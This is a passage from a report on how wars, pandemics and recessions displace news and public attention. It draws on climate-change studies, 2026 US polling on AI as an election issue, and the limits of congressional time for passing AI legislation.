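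A huge story might distract officials as well as editors, so relief could fall even if news coverage had no effect. To check this, Eisensee and Strömberg repeated their analysis without the four Summer Olympics that had caused political trouble (1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984), and again without the third of each year's observations when the news was most crowded. The pattern held both times. It is also hard to see why an ambassador would declare more disasters just because there was little other news. However, the Olympic result alone implies that a news story raises the chance of relief by 110 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate may be imprecise, or the Olympics may also reduce relief in some way unrelated to television news.

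News coverage made the most difference to relief for borderline disasters, which reach the news only when little else is happening. A story raised their chance of relief by around 70 percentage points, though with a wide margin of error. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, because many would have received aid anyway and many others never would. If AI risk is similar, a war will mainly displace moderately important stories, such as a worrying test result or a critical report, while an AI disaster that killed many people would lead the news in any week.

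COVID-19 drew far more attention away from other issues than the Olympics did. In *How COVID-19 Displaced Climate Change*, Rauchfleisch, Siegen and Vogler (2021) searched more than a million articles that 34 Swiss news outlets published between April 2019 and October 2020. They used the coverage up to January 2020 to project how much climate news would have appeared without the pandemic. The outlets published 46% less than projected, or about 60 fewer articles a day. Swiss Twitter users posted 55% fewer tweets about climate change than projected.

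These figures probably overstate the displacement. The projection starts from 2019, when school strikes and a Swiss national election had pushed climate coverage unusually high, so some decline was likely anyway. The pandemic also stopped many of the marches and conferences that produce climate stories, so editors had less climate news to print and less room for it. Some newsrooms also reassigned their climate reporters. In the European Journalism Observatory's *Lacking time, but not interest*, an employee of the conservation group WWF recalls that several Swedish outlets had just hired climate reporters or set up climate desks, but most of those reporters were soon covering the pandemic.

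Biancalana and Loreti looked for a similar effect in Italy after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They collected 1,264 articles about the environment that *Corriere della Sera*, the country's most-read newspaper, published in the first year of the war. Coverage was lowest in May 2022. April and May were the only months in which more of these articles mentioned the war or the energy crisis than mentioned climate change. Environmental coverage then grew, and the researchers concluded that the war had overshadowed it only temporarily.

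This evidence is weaker than the Swiss evidence. The researchers had no count from before the invasion, so they could not say how far coverage had fallen, and a severe summer drought would have increased it with or without a war. Coverage was also not lowest in March, as it should have been if the fighting itself had displaced the environment. Biancalana and Loreti point instead to the debate in May over a European embargo on Russian oil and gas, which alarmed a country that relied heavily on Russian gas. On that reading, energy prices displaced the environment more than the war did.

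### What Americans stopped naming

Gallup's open question has recorded several abrupt shifts in what Americans consider the country's most important problem. In early September 2001, 39% named an economic problem. By October, after the attacks of 11 September, terrorism had displaced the economy and only 20% named one, although the United States was in a recession and the economy had not improved.

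Between January and February 2008, the share of respondents naming the economy in general as the most important problem rose from 18% to 34%, overtaking the share naming the Iraq war, according to Gallup's *Economy Surpasses Iraq as Most Important Problem*. The table shows how three other problems Gallup tracked had fared by March.

| Problem named | January 2008 | February 2008 | March 2008 | Fall from January to March, as a share of January's figure |
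|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq war | 25% | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| Healthcare | 13% | 12% | 8% | 38% |
| Illegal immigration | 11% | 9% | 6% | 45% |

The war lost the smallest share of its mentions, perhaps because American soldiers were still dying in it. Immigration lost nearly half its mentions in two months. Among these three issues, the smaller the issue, the larger the share it lost. Three issues are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern is common, a very small issue such as AI risk would be especially vulnerable to such losses.

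The share of Americans who named some aspect of the economy as the most important problem kept rising as banks failed that autumn. Gallup found that it was 77% in December 2008. The Washington Examiner's *What is the nation's most important problem?* (2009) reports that it reached 86% in February 2009, when few people named anything else. Politicians in Washington were already arguing about healthcare reform in May 2009, yet Gallup (2009) found that only 9% of Americans named healthcare, compared with 31% in January 1994, when President Clinton was promoting his own reform. Congress passed President Obama's plan in March 2010, though Clinton's had failed, so a low reading in one month does not reliably predict what a legislature will do within a year.

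Public concern about immigration rose again when the economy recovered. McCarthy (2017) reports in *Mentions of Economy as Top US Problem Lowest Since 2007* that after 2009 Americans became gradually less likely to name economic issues as the country's top problem and more likely to name others, including immigration and healthcare. By March 2017 only 8% named the economy in general. The recovery may have freed attention for immigration, but it was probably not the only cause, since Donald Trump had just won the presidency after campaigning largely on the issue.

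### Whether worry runs out

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new threat reduces worry about old ones. The psychologist Elke Weber developed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. If it is right, a crisis will both distract people from climate change and lead them to report less worry about it when asked directly in a survey. A rival hypothesis, affect generalisation, predicts instead that anxiety about one threat spreads to others.

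Recessions provide some of the best support for the finite pool of worry. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews studies from Britain and the United States in which concern about climate change seemed to decline during the downturn that began in 2008. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) adds that people expressed this decline as doubt that the problem was real or severe. But other events in those years could also have encouraged doubt, including the leak of climate scientists' emails in 2009 and the disappointing United Nations summit in Copenhagen a month later.

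COVID-19 allowed a better test, because it arrived suddenly and some researchers had surveyed people not long before. Evensen and colleagues questioned the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Of four questions about how serious climate change was, only the one about its seriousness for "you and your family" showed a significant change. The average answer fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, or 0.09 standard deviations, which was below the researchers' 0.10 threshold for a small effect. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% of respondents chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. Meanwhile, the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell by 56%, from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the following months.

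Two surveys 14 months apart cannot show what happened in between. School strikes and Australian bushfires may have increased concern during 2019, and the pandemic may then have brought it back down. The surveys also measured how serious people thought the problem was, and someone can think a problem is very serious without feeling anxious about it.

In *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Reduce Attention to Environmental Issues?*, a survey of 634 Belgian parents, average environmental attitudes also barely changed during the pandemic. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.737 in September 2019 and 0.731 in the summer of 2020, a difference that chance could easily explain. The parents also became slightly more diligent about sorting and reducing their household waste. But by the study's estimates, those who strongly agreed that the country should postpone green measures to save the economy scored nearly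 0.05 lower than before, while those who strongly disagreed scored about 0.02 higher. Whether parents put their own health before the environment made much less difference.

The researchers asked about these priorities only in the second survey, so some parents may have lost interest in the environment for other reasons and then become more willing to postpone green measures. Still, the result fits the recession studies in suggesting that economic fears reduce concern about climate change more than fear of illness does.

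Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured both attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. Their data included about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, according to their early poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020). As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. People who became more worried about COVID-19 also tended to become more worried about climate change. These results are evidence that only attention is finite, and one of the researchers was Weber, the psychologist who developed the idea of a finite pool of worry.

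In *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, Smirnov and Hsieh (2022) analysed nearly 19 million tweets and reached a different conclusion. When cases and deaths rose, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and the tweets they did post contained less fear and anger. Their university announced the result under the headline *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). But tweets show only what people choose to publish. If frightened amateurs stop posting about the climate while professional campaigners continue, the average tweet becomes calmer even if everyone is as worried as before. A change in who was posting also explained part of the apparent shift in the Bluesky study.

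Ukrainians who said the war had changed their lives the most were more likely to be highly worried about climate-related weather than those who reported less change. If worry is finite, the war should have left them with less of it for other issues. Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainian adults from the autumn of 2023, in the second year of the full-scale invasion. Respondents rated how much the war had changed their lives, from 0 to 10, and said how worried they were about personally experiencing bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years. Of those who gave the war a 10, 56% were highly worried about the weather, compared with 44% of those who gave it 5 or less. After adjusting for age, sex and place of residence, the odds of high rather than low worry were 2.35 times as great in the group that gave it a 10.

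This contradicts a simple version of the finite pool, but it does not show that war makes people worry about the climate. The survey took place once, and there are no comparable figures from before the invasion. Anxious people, and people who tend to choose high ratings on any scale, may have rated both questions highly. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam had also just flooded a large area, so some Ukrainians may not have separated environmental damage from the war.

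Most Americans experience a foreign war from a distance, and findings conflict on whether such a war lowers support for climate action. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite an experiment in which reminding Europeans of COVID-19 or Russian aggression lowered their support for climate policies. They also cite one in Germany in which the war in Ukraine did not reduce willingness to support climate action.

### Why attention falls more readily than worry

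Someone who spends an hour reading about a war cannot spend that hour reading about the climate, but they can go on believing that climate change is dangerous through months of thinking about other things. Familiarity also helps the belief last. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry by 2020, after they had heard about it for a decade or more.

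Part of the difference also comes from how researchers measure attention and worry. Counts of tweets and answers to an open question capture what people bring up unprompted. A survey about worry names the issue, which briefly restores the attention the crisis had taken away, and attention can itself create worry. The psychologist Leaf Van Boven and colleagues found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing, as CU Boulder's *Waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) reports.

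During a crisis, surveys may therefore overstate how much people worry about climate change. People may hardly feel the worry until someone mentions the subject, as a survey does. This makes reminders valuable to campaigners during a crisis, provided they can find an outlet for them.

### How long displacement lasted

At *Corriere della Sera*, environmental coverage was rising again within about four months of the invasion. The pandemic's effect lasted longer. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that Americans' sharing of climate links on Facebook fell by 80% in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and drought, and then dropped back. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) found that people on Twitter expressed less worry about the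 climate when COVID-19 was more severe, but this relationship weakened in 2021 and again in 2022.

Economic crises have tended to last longer on the public agenda. The share of Americans naming an economic problem fell quickly at first, from 86% in February 2009 to 69% in May, but the share naming the economy in general did not return to 2007 levels until about 2017. *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Reduce Attention to Environmental Issues?* describes a much older case. In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for the environment to dominate politics in the years ahead. An economic crisis began the next year, and by this account the environment did not return to the global agenda until the Brundtland report on sustainable development in 1987. That is probably an overstatement, since governments signed treaties on air pollution and the ozone layer in the meantime.

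Newsroom cuts can prolong the decline in attention, because an outlet that has lost its specialists cannot easily restore coverage once a crisis is over. In Sweden, the environment topped the agenda in the 1988 election, and interest then faded through the 1990s. The University of Gothenburg's *Spirals of Attention. Environmental Journalism in the Swedish News Media* describes how editors around the country cut back environmental journalism over the same period.

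An event that is crowded out of the news even briefly may never be covered. Eisensee and Strömberg found that 85% of the disasters that made the news did so on only one day, typically soon after they happened. A flood that went unreported because of the Olympics was rarely covered afterwards. A report on AI risk published in the first week of a war would probably be overlooked in the same way, although the subject itself could return to the news later. Groups that choose their own publication dates can make this less likely. American television news was least crowded in May and June and most crowded in September and November, at least up to the early 2000s.

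### Climate change as a guide to AI risk

Like climate change, AI risk is abstract, most people learn about it from experts, and its worst harms lie in the future. Djerf-Pierre attributes the weakness of environmental news to the problems being long-term, complex and uncertain, which is at least as true of an AI catastrophe. But wildfires and droughts brought attention back to climate change during the pandemic, and AI risk has had few such events so far.

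AI changes much faster than the climate does, so developers will keep making news during a war or recession. But that speed also makes lost attention more harmful. A year's delay is a small part of the history of climate policy, whereas AI companies may release several generations of systems in that time, and campaigners may come back with proposed rules that no longer fit the technology.

Many people also use AI every day, which should help keep it in their minds as an issue even when a war pushes it out of the news, as can happen with climate change. Daily use may do less for concern about AI risk, because a chatbot that reliably helps with homework or emails gives its user little reason to think about catastrophe.

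The biggest uncertainty is whether worry about AI risk would hold up in a crisis as well as worry about climate change did in 2020. By then people had been hearing about climate change for decades, and many had made up their minds. AI risk is a newer subject, and opinions about it are probably less settled. In that respect it may be closer to climate change in 2008, when concern seems to have fallen with the economy. If so, a recession could reduce concern about AI risk as well as attention to it.

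## Where AI ranked during the Iran war and the 2026 US midterms

Very few Americans named AI when pollsters asked them in 2026 for the country's most important problem, and very few had named it in the months before the war with Iran. Yet in October, shortly before the midterm elections, about a third of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote when a survey mentioned it. Researchers can use the 2026 polls to test whether other issues crowd out concern about AI itself, which they could not do with the climate studies. The results are hard to interpret, though, because so few people named AI before the war that the number could hardly fall.

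### From the February strikes to the November election

Immigration held the public's attention at the start of the year. In January, federal agents on an immigration operation in Minneapolis shot dead two American citizens, and large protests followed. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans naming immigration as the most important problem rose from 10% in January to 20% in February.

The United States and Israel launched military strikes on Iran on 28 February. Fox 29's *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is* notes that Gallup had already finished its February interviews, which ran from the 2nd to the 16th. The poll therefore measured opinion just before the war.

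In April, Associated Press' *Trump's approval on the economy has fallen in last month* (2026) linked the president's falling approval to the war's effect on prices. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely fought districts which two everyday costs troubled them most. Groceries came first at 44%, followed by petrol and transport at 42%. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought the economy was getting worse rose from 62% in February to 76% in May.

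By the summer there were negotiations to end the war, but Ipsos' *Americans' economic frustrations to loom large in 2026 midterms* (2026) found that 59% of people were not confident that these would bring petrol prices back to normal. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that petrol prices rose another 9.1% in September and that energy as a whole cost 20.4% more than a year earlier. Health insurance had also become more expensive. Extra federal subsidies for people who buy their own cover ran out at the end of 2025, and the health research group KFF estimated that subsidised customers would pay 114% more on average to keep the same plan, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). All 435 seats in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate were at stake in the election on 3 November.

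### What people named without prompting

Gallup sorts the answers to its open-ended question into nearly fifty categories. The closest to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". The table compares that category with the largest ones in each month from January to September 2026.

| Problem named (%) | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
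| All economic problems | 28 | 25 | 32 | 32 | 37 | 36 | 28 | 38 | 31 |
| Government, poor leadership | 32 | 29 | 28 | 28 | 26 | 26 | 28 | 25 | 30 |
| Immigration | 10 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| War in the Middle East | 1 | <0.5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Computers and technology | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The technology category is an imperfect measure of concern about AI, and a worse measure of concern about AI risk. It can include complaints about phones or social media, and it can miss people who worry mainly that AI will take their job or raise their electricity bill, since their answers may be counted under unemployment or the cost of living. Still, it would have to understate concern about AI by a very large factor for AI to be as big an issue as immigration.

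Because Gallup surveys about 1,200 people and rounds its results, a published 1% can represent 6 to 17 respondents. In July the category had only three. After allowing for Gallup's weighting, the sampling error on a share this small is roughly 0.8 points either way, so the true share behind a published 1% could be anywhere from 0.2% to nearly 2%. One percent of American adults is more than 2.5 million people, which is plenty to sustain a campaign group, but few politicians would notice them among the voters who are angry about prices.

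The whole series, including the 1% readings in August and September, is consistent with no change. Gallup (2026) shows that the category reached 1% in four of the eleven months from November to September, including December 2025, well before the war. If the true share was 0.4% throughout, or about five people in a typical sample, chance alone would produce six or more, and so a published 1%, in about one month in three, which is very close to the observed four in eleven.

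AI did somewhat better in July, when Pew Research Center (2026) asked people which one issue they most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. Of the 1,793 people who answered in their own words, 2% named technology or AI, the same share as crime and more than education or the environment, which had 1% each. Foreign policy, the category that would have covered the war, had only 4%.

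The gap between Pew's 36 people and Gallup's three in the same month is too large to be chance, and the wording of the questions is a more likely cause. Gallup asked for the country's most important problem, while Pew's respondents were choosing a topic for candidates and could pick one they thought politicians neglect. Pew also ran its survey mostly online, where people have more time to think than on the telephone.

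*In Their Own Words* (2026), a weekly survey by Napolitan News Service, gives a better view of how quickly the war changed the issues people named. Napolitan asks registered voters for the most important issue and publishes the leading answers. Just before the war showed up in the results, 30% named the economy.

| Edition | Iran, foreign policy or war | Economy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 29% | 24% |
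| 16 March | 26% | 23% |
| 23 March | 29% | Second place |
| 20 April | 31% | Second place |
| 27 April | 25% | 29% |
| 25 May | 24% | 33% |
| 22 June | 15% | 34% |

The economy's share fell seven points in two weeks and regained nearly all of that by late April. It then rose above its pre-war level, probably in part because the war had raised the cost of living. The war's share halved between April and June, although the war had not ended.

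These figures for the war are far higher than Gallup's, and much of the difference comes from how answers are grouped. Napolitan News Service uses AI software to sort the answers and adds together everything about Iran, foreign policy and war. Combining the similar categories in Gallup's April table raises the war's share from 8% to 14%. That is still less than half of Napolitan's 31%, so two surveys that both let people answer freely can produce quite different figures even for a very large issue.

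### What happens when a survey supplies the list

In its July survey, Pew Research Center tested how the question's format affects the answers. It asked half of its sample the open question and gave the other half the same question with five issues to choose from, plus an "other" box. Because the split was random, the difference between the halves comes from the format.

| Issue | Open question | Listed options |
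|---|---|---|
| Economy | 27% | 47% |
| Healthcare | 4% | 19% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% |
| Education | 1% | 5% |
| Technology or AI | 2% | Not listed |
| Don't know or no answer | 27% | 2% |

More than a quarter of people could not name an issue unaided, but nearly everyone could pick one from a list. The share choosing healthcare was almost five times as high with the list, so people seem to care about it when reminded but not think of it readily on their own. AI could only appear in the list version if someone typed it into the "other" box, and no more than a few percent of people typed anything that Pew Research Center did not assign to another category. A reader who saw only the list version might conclude that nobody wanted candidates to discuss AI.

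Navigator Research's May survey suggests that AI would not have jumped as healthcare did if Pew had listed it. The survey asked which of 23 issues should be Congress's top priority. AI was on the list for the first time, and 1% chose it. Counting second choices as well, AI reached 2%, the same as housing, education and abortion. The conflict with Iran did little better, with 2% as a first choice and 6% as a first or second choice.

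A long list can divide support for an issue, though. The share of Navigator's respondents who chose threats to democracy fell from 23% in February to 12% in May. But the May list also offered two new options, the integrity of elections and reining in government overreach, which drew 5% and 6%, together equal to the 11-point drop. Voters probably still cared about democracy but spread their answers across more options. AI faced a similar problem, because someone who worried about AI taking jobs could choose jobs and the economy.

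Percentages are far higher when people can call as many issues important as they like. The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October. According to EconoTimes, 85% put the economy among the most important issues for their vote, 84% the cost of living, 69% healthcare, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI. These figures add up to 337%, so the average respondent chose more than three of these five issues. The 35% shows that many people take AI seriously, but not that a third of voters would choose a candidate because of it.

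*Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports answers to a second question from the same survey, about priorities for the next Congress. About four in ten registered voters wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority, and as many said the same of investigating the Trump administration. The share was around half for reducing the budget deficit, seven in ten for ending the war and eight in ten for lowering the cost of living. Fewer voters prioritized ending military aid to Israel (three in ten) or supporting the president's agenda (two in ten).

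Results also depend on how strongly the response options are worded. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters in Pew's October survey called the economy "very important" to their vote. Khatib's figure for the economy is only 50%, because that question counted people who called it "extremely important". The 50% matches the Gallup midterm poll described in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), in which the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest. In the Gallup poll, 30% rated data-centre construction extremely important, though that question measures AI as an issue rather than AI risk.

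The next table puts the main results side by side.

| Survey in 2026 | How people answered | AI | Iran war | Economy or costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | Named a problem unaided | 1% (technology) | 7% (Middle East) | 31% (all economic) |
| Navigator Research, May | Chose up to two of 23 issues | 2% | 6% | 30% (inflation and living costs) |
| AP-NORC, October, in EconoTimes | Could call any number important | 35% | 64% | 85% (economy) |
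| AP-NORC, October, in Sanders and Catalini | Could call any number a high priority for Congress | About 40% (AI laws) | About 70% (ending it) | About 80% (lowering costs) |

The economy's figure is less than three times as high in the third row as in the first, while the war's is about nine times as high and AI's is 35 times as high. The surveys differ in too many ways for these ratios to be exact, but the contrast is large. People who care about the economy tend to bring it up themselves, whereas nearly all the people who say AI matters to them do so only after a pollster has raised it.

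### What congressional staff thought voters wanted

Members of Congress rely partly on their senior staff to tell them what voters care about. In a survey for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, senior staff picked the three issues they thought would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Only 6% picked AI and data centres (7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff), while 93% picked inflation and the cost of living, 74% the economy, 37% healthcare and 23% national security or foreign policy.

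The staff seem to have been about right on how many voters would put AI first. Their low figure fits the 2% in Navigator's survey much better than the 35% in AP-NORC's. A member of Congress who listens to them will therefore hear that AI is a minor election issue, even if many constituents would support new rules if asked.

Congressional staff do not always judge voters' priorities well. Only 5% of them put voting rights and protecting democracy among the top three issues, fewer than the 6% who chose AI. But 20% of the voters Navigator surveyed ranked threats to democracy first or second, and Hartig found that clear majorities in both parties called the future of democracy very important to their vote. The 6% figure is therefore better evidence of how Congress saw AI than of how voters did.

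### Whether the war pushed AI out

One reading of these polls is that the war and the price rises displaced AI. The war clearly displaced some issues, since the economy lost seven points in Napolitan's survey. Immigration fell even further in Gallup's polls, from 20% in February to 8% in May, although most of that fall may only have been the shock of Minneapolis wearing off, since immigration had been at 10% in January. If such large issues lost ground, a small one like AI probably did too.

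The other reading is that AI had too little salience to lose. The technology category was already below 0.5% in January and February. A fall from 0.4% to 0.2% would not show in Gallup's rounded figures, and pooling several months would hardly help. Four months of polls on each side of the war's start would give about 4,800 interviews per period, and such a fall would mean about 19 mentions before and 10 after. That difference would be just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

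By July, mentions of the war in the Middle East had fallen to 3%, their lowest level since the strikes, and mentions of economic problems were back at their January level of 28%. If those subjects had been crowding out AI, some mentions of AI should have appeared once they receded, but only three of 1,200 respondents gave an answer in the technology category. Between June and July, mentions of immigration rose from 9% to 12%, race relations from 3% to 5%, and elections and democracy from 2% to 4%. Mentions of the war and of technology both rose in August and September, which is the opposite of crowding out, though the technology numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

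The evidence therefore favours the second reading for the public agenda, though the war could still have prevented a rise. AI advanced quickly in 2026, and in a quieter year it might have reached 3% or 4%. A month's lull gave little time for such a rise to appear, because reporters and campaigners would first have had to win people's attention.

An international comparison also suggests that AI can rank low even without a war. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) describes a survey in 107 countries in which answers fell into 12 broad categories, with the economy first. About 1,000 people in each country were interviewed between March and October 2025, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). The United States was one of only nine countries where politics came first.

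Americans' discontent with government has been much steadier than their concern about the war. Between 25% and 32% of Americans named the government or poor leadership in every month from January to September, more than three times the share naming the Middle East war at its peak. A US campaign on AI therefore has to compete for attention with discontent about government constantly, but with a war only at times. In most other countries, the economy is likely to be the steadier competing concern.

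### Concern about AI during the war

When asked directly, people expressed high concern about AI in September, seven months into the conflict. Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults that month, and EconoTimes reports that 91% considered guardrails on AI important. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they might slow development. These questions are closer to AI risk than those in the election surveys, but respondents did not have to weigh AI against other issues or give anything up by agreeing.

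The combination of high concern and low salience resembles that of climate change during COVID-19. The evidence for AI is weaker, because the best climate studies questioned the same people before and during the pandemic. A single poll in September cannot show whether concern about AI had been higher in February. It shows only that the war had not eliminated that concern.

Gallup's *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries* reports that in March, as fighting intensified in the first weeks of the war, Americans' average worry across 16 domestic issues was lower than a year before. A finite pool of worry would predict this drop, but partisanship explains it at least as well. Republicans' worry had fallen sharply, which Gallup connects with Donald Trump being in his second year back in office, and people often think better of the country's condition when their own party governs.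 Healthcare worried 61% of adults a great deal.

### Measuring AI's share of the news

Polls measure only the public agenda. The war could have pushed AI off front pages without changing what people told Gallup, because so few named AI to begin with. To find out, researchers would have to count news stories. Media Cloud and GDELT, two open databases of online news, let them calculate the share of stories that mention AI each day. Google Trends gives a similar curve for searches, scaled so that the peak in the chosen period equals 100.

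A fall in those curves after 28 February would not by itself show that the war was the cause. In the third week of February, heads of government and the leaders of large AI companies met at a global AI summit in New Delhi, hosted by India. AI coverage was therefore probably above its usual level just before the strikes and would have dropped in March anyway. The Swiss study of climate news had the same problem, because its comparison started from an unusually busy year.

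A steady or rising curve would be just as ambiguous. Armed forces use AI to analyse intelligence and help choose targets, so some war stories mention AI. An automatic search counts those stories together with reports on AI risk, so the total could stay the same even if warnings about future systems disappeared from the news.

Researchers could better judge whether the war reduced AI coverage by using the approach of the Olympics study. They could compare days when the war unexpectedly filled the news with days when little happened, counting only AI stories unrelated to the fighting. Companies and research groups usually plan their announcements before they know what the day's war news will be, so if similar announcements got less coverage on the heavy days, the war would be the likely reason. Counting minor reports separately from major ones would also help, since Eisensee and Strömberg found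 that coverage of borderline stories depends most on how much other news there is.

### Signs that AI is becoming more important

The clearest change in 2026 was in what pollsters asked. Navigator Research left AI off the issue list in the first four rounds of its battleground survey, from February 2025 to February 2026, then added it in May. By October, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) included AI among 13 issues when asking which party people trusted more, and 49% said neither on AI. Pollsters have limited room in a questionnaire, so including AI means someone expected it to matter in the election.

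Polling on AI can also draw more attention to it. Reporters can write stories about the results, which candidates then read, much as in the feedback loops that Hilgartner and Bosk described. But by September, the public's unprompted answers did not reflect this attention. The first result from a poll question also cannot show a trend. The 1% for AI in Navigator Research's May survey might have been zero or 2% a year earlier. AP-NORC's 35% has the same limit unless the pollsters ask the question again in the same words.

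## Competition for legislative time

Legislatures pass many laws on subjects that hardly any voter names in a poll, so AI's low salience does not rule out a law on AI risk. But such a law needs legislative time, which is scarcer than space in the news. A newspaper can cover a war and AI in the same issue, while a legislature's full chamber debates one bill at a time. In the United States, both chambers must also approve identical wording before the current Congress ends. The 119th Congress runs from January 2025 to January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires.

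The internet gave journalists almost unlimited space, but Congress has had 100 senators since 1959 and 435 voting representatives for most of the past century. The demands on them have grown to "staggering proportions", according to "Problem-Solving Constraints and Legislative Institutions", a chapter of Adler and Wilkerson's *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* (2013). The book reports that Congress passed about 750 laws per two-year term in the 1940s and 1950s and about 450 in the 1990s and 2000s, while the number of pages of new law per term rose from around 2,600 to well over 6,000. The average law therefore grew from three or four pages to more than thirteen. A small bill is now less likely to pass alone, but large bills have more room to include it.

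### From draft to law

Drafting AI legislation takes expert staff. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft AI bill. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would require AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or destroying over $1 billion of property. Fines could reach $1 million a day. Few congressional staff know enough about AI to write and defend thresholds like these.

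A committee then has to hold hearings and agree on amendments. Its chair decides which bills get that time, and a bill that falls under several committees' jurisdiction needs time from each. President Carter's 1977 energy plan went to nineteen House committees, according to the political scientist Glen Krutz's book on large combined bills. A broad AI bill could also need time from several committees.

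Floor time is the scarcest resource, especially in the Senate. The majority leader decides the order in which bills come up, and Senator Jeff Bingaman's *Scheduling* explains that the possibility of extended debate affects that choice. Ending debate on a contested bill takes 60 votes, a day's wait and up to 30 more hours. Opponents can often make the Senate go through this twice, which can use up most of a week even if the bill passes. In the autumn of 2025, confirming the president's nominees one by one was taking so long that Senate Republicans changed the rules to approve them in batches.

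The Senate can pass a bill in seconds if no senator objects, so the floor time a bill needs depends heavily on how much senators disagree about it. A leader who says there is no time for an AI bill may mean that senators would argue over it for a week, whereas a bill with wide support would take an afternoon.

Finally, the two chambers have to agree on a single text. A few party leaders and committee chairs do most of this work, often in the same weeks that they are negotiating the budget and the defence bill.

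### Business that Congress cannot put off

Much of the calendar is full before any member proposes anything. In *Setting the Agenda in the U.S. Senate* (1977), the political scientist Jack Walker arranged the Senate's business on a scale from required to chosen. At the required end were problems that recur regularly, such as the yearly spending bills, followed by problems that recur irregularly and then by crises. At the other end was a much smaller set of problems that senators chose to take up.

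Adler and Wilkerson call the two ends compulsory and discretionary. *Assignment of Bills across Issue Types* (2013) defines a recurring compulsory bill as one where doing nothing changes the policy. A permanent law stays as it is if Congress ignores it, but if Congress ignores a spending bill, the money stops and offices close. Congress has 12 regular spending bills to deal with each year, as McNellis notes in *Changes in the House of Representatives’ Initial Consideration of Regular Appropriations Measures* (2021). It also has to deal with many programmes that expire after a few years.

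To find these bills, the two researchers searched titles and summaries for words such as "reauthorize" and checked the results by hand, about a thousand bills per term. Almost any subject can get a bill introduced, but they found that compulsory issues make up a growing share of the agenda as bills advance. Adler and Wilkerson (2013) conclude in *Agenda Setting in a Problem-Solving Legislature* that attention to compulsory issues "supplants opportunities to take up other matters".

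The time left for legislation outside the budget varies widely from year to year. Budget-related votes made up 17.8% of recorded House votes in 2013 and 47.0% in 2014, according to Brookings (2017), and in earlier years the share ranged from about 12% to 53%. Votes are an imperfect measure of time, since the debate before a vote may last a minute or a week.

AI risk is discretionary business for Congress because no broad federal law on it is about to expire. A disaster could suddenly make it compulsory, as the attacks of 11 September did for airport security. An expiry date could also do so, but less abruptly. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would block certain state laws for only three years, so a future Congress would have to return to the subject or let the states resume regulating. The draft also included a compulsory item, the renewal of the 2015 law under which companies share information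 about cyberattacks. Congress had been struggling to agree on a long-term extension of that law, and including it gave members another reason to find time for the bill.

### What governments drop when foreign affairs take over

*Effects of the Core Functions of Government on the Diversity of Executive Agendas* (Jennings, Bevan and colleagues, 2011) looks for a similar pattern in what governments say they will do. It covers the annual speeches, such as the State of the Union address, in which the governments of Britain, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States set out their plans. The longest series ran from 1945 to 2008. Coders sorted about 50,000 statements into 19 topics.

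The researchers expected that a government would cover a narrower range of subjects when it paid more attention to what they called its core functions: the economy, international affairs, defence, law and order, and running the government itself. Other subjects, including immigration and technology, were "selective", meaning that a government could choose whether to take them up. To measure the range, they used a formula from information theory:

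H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ)

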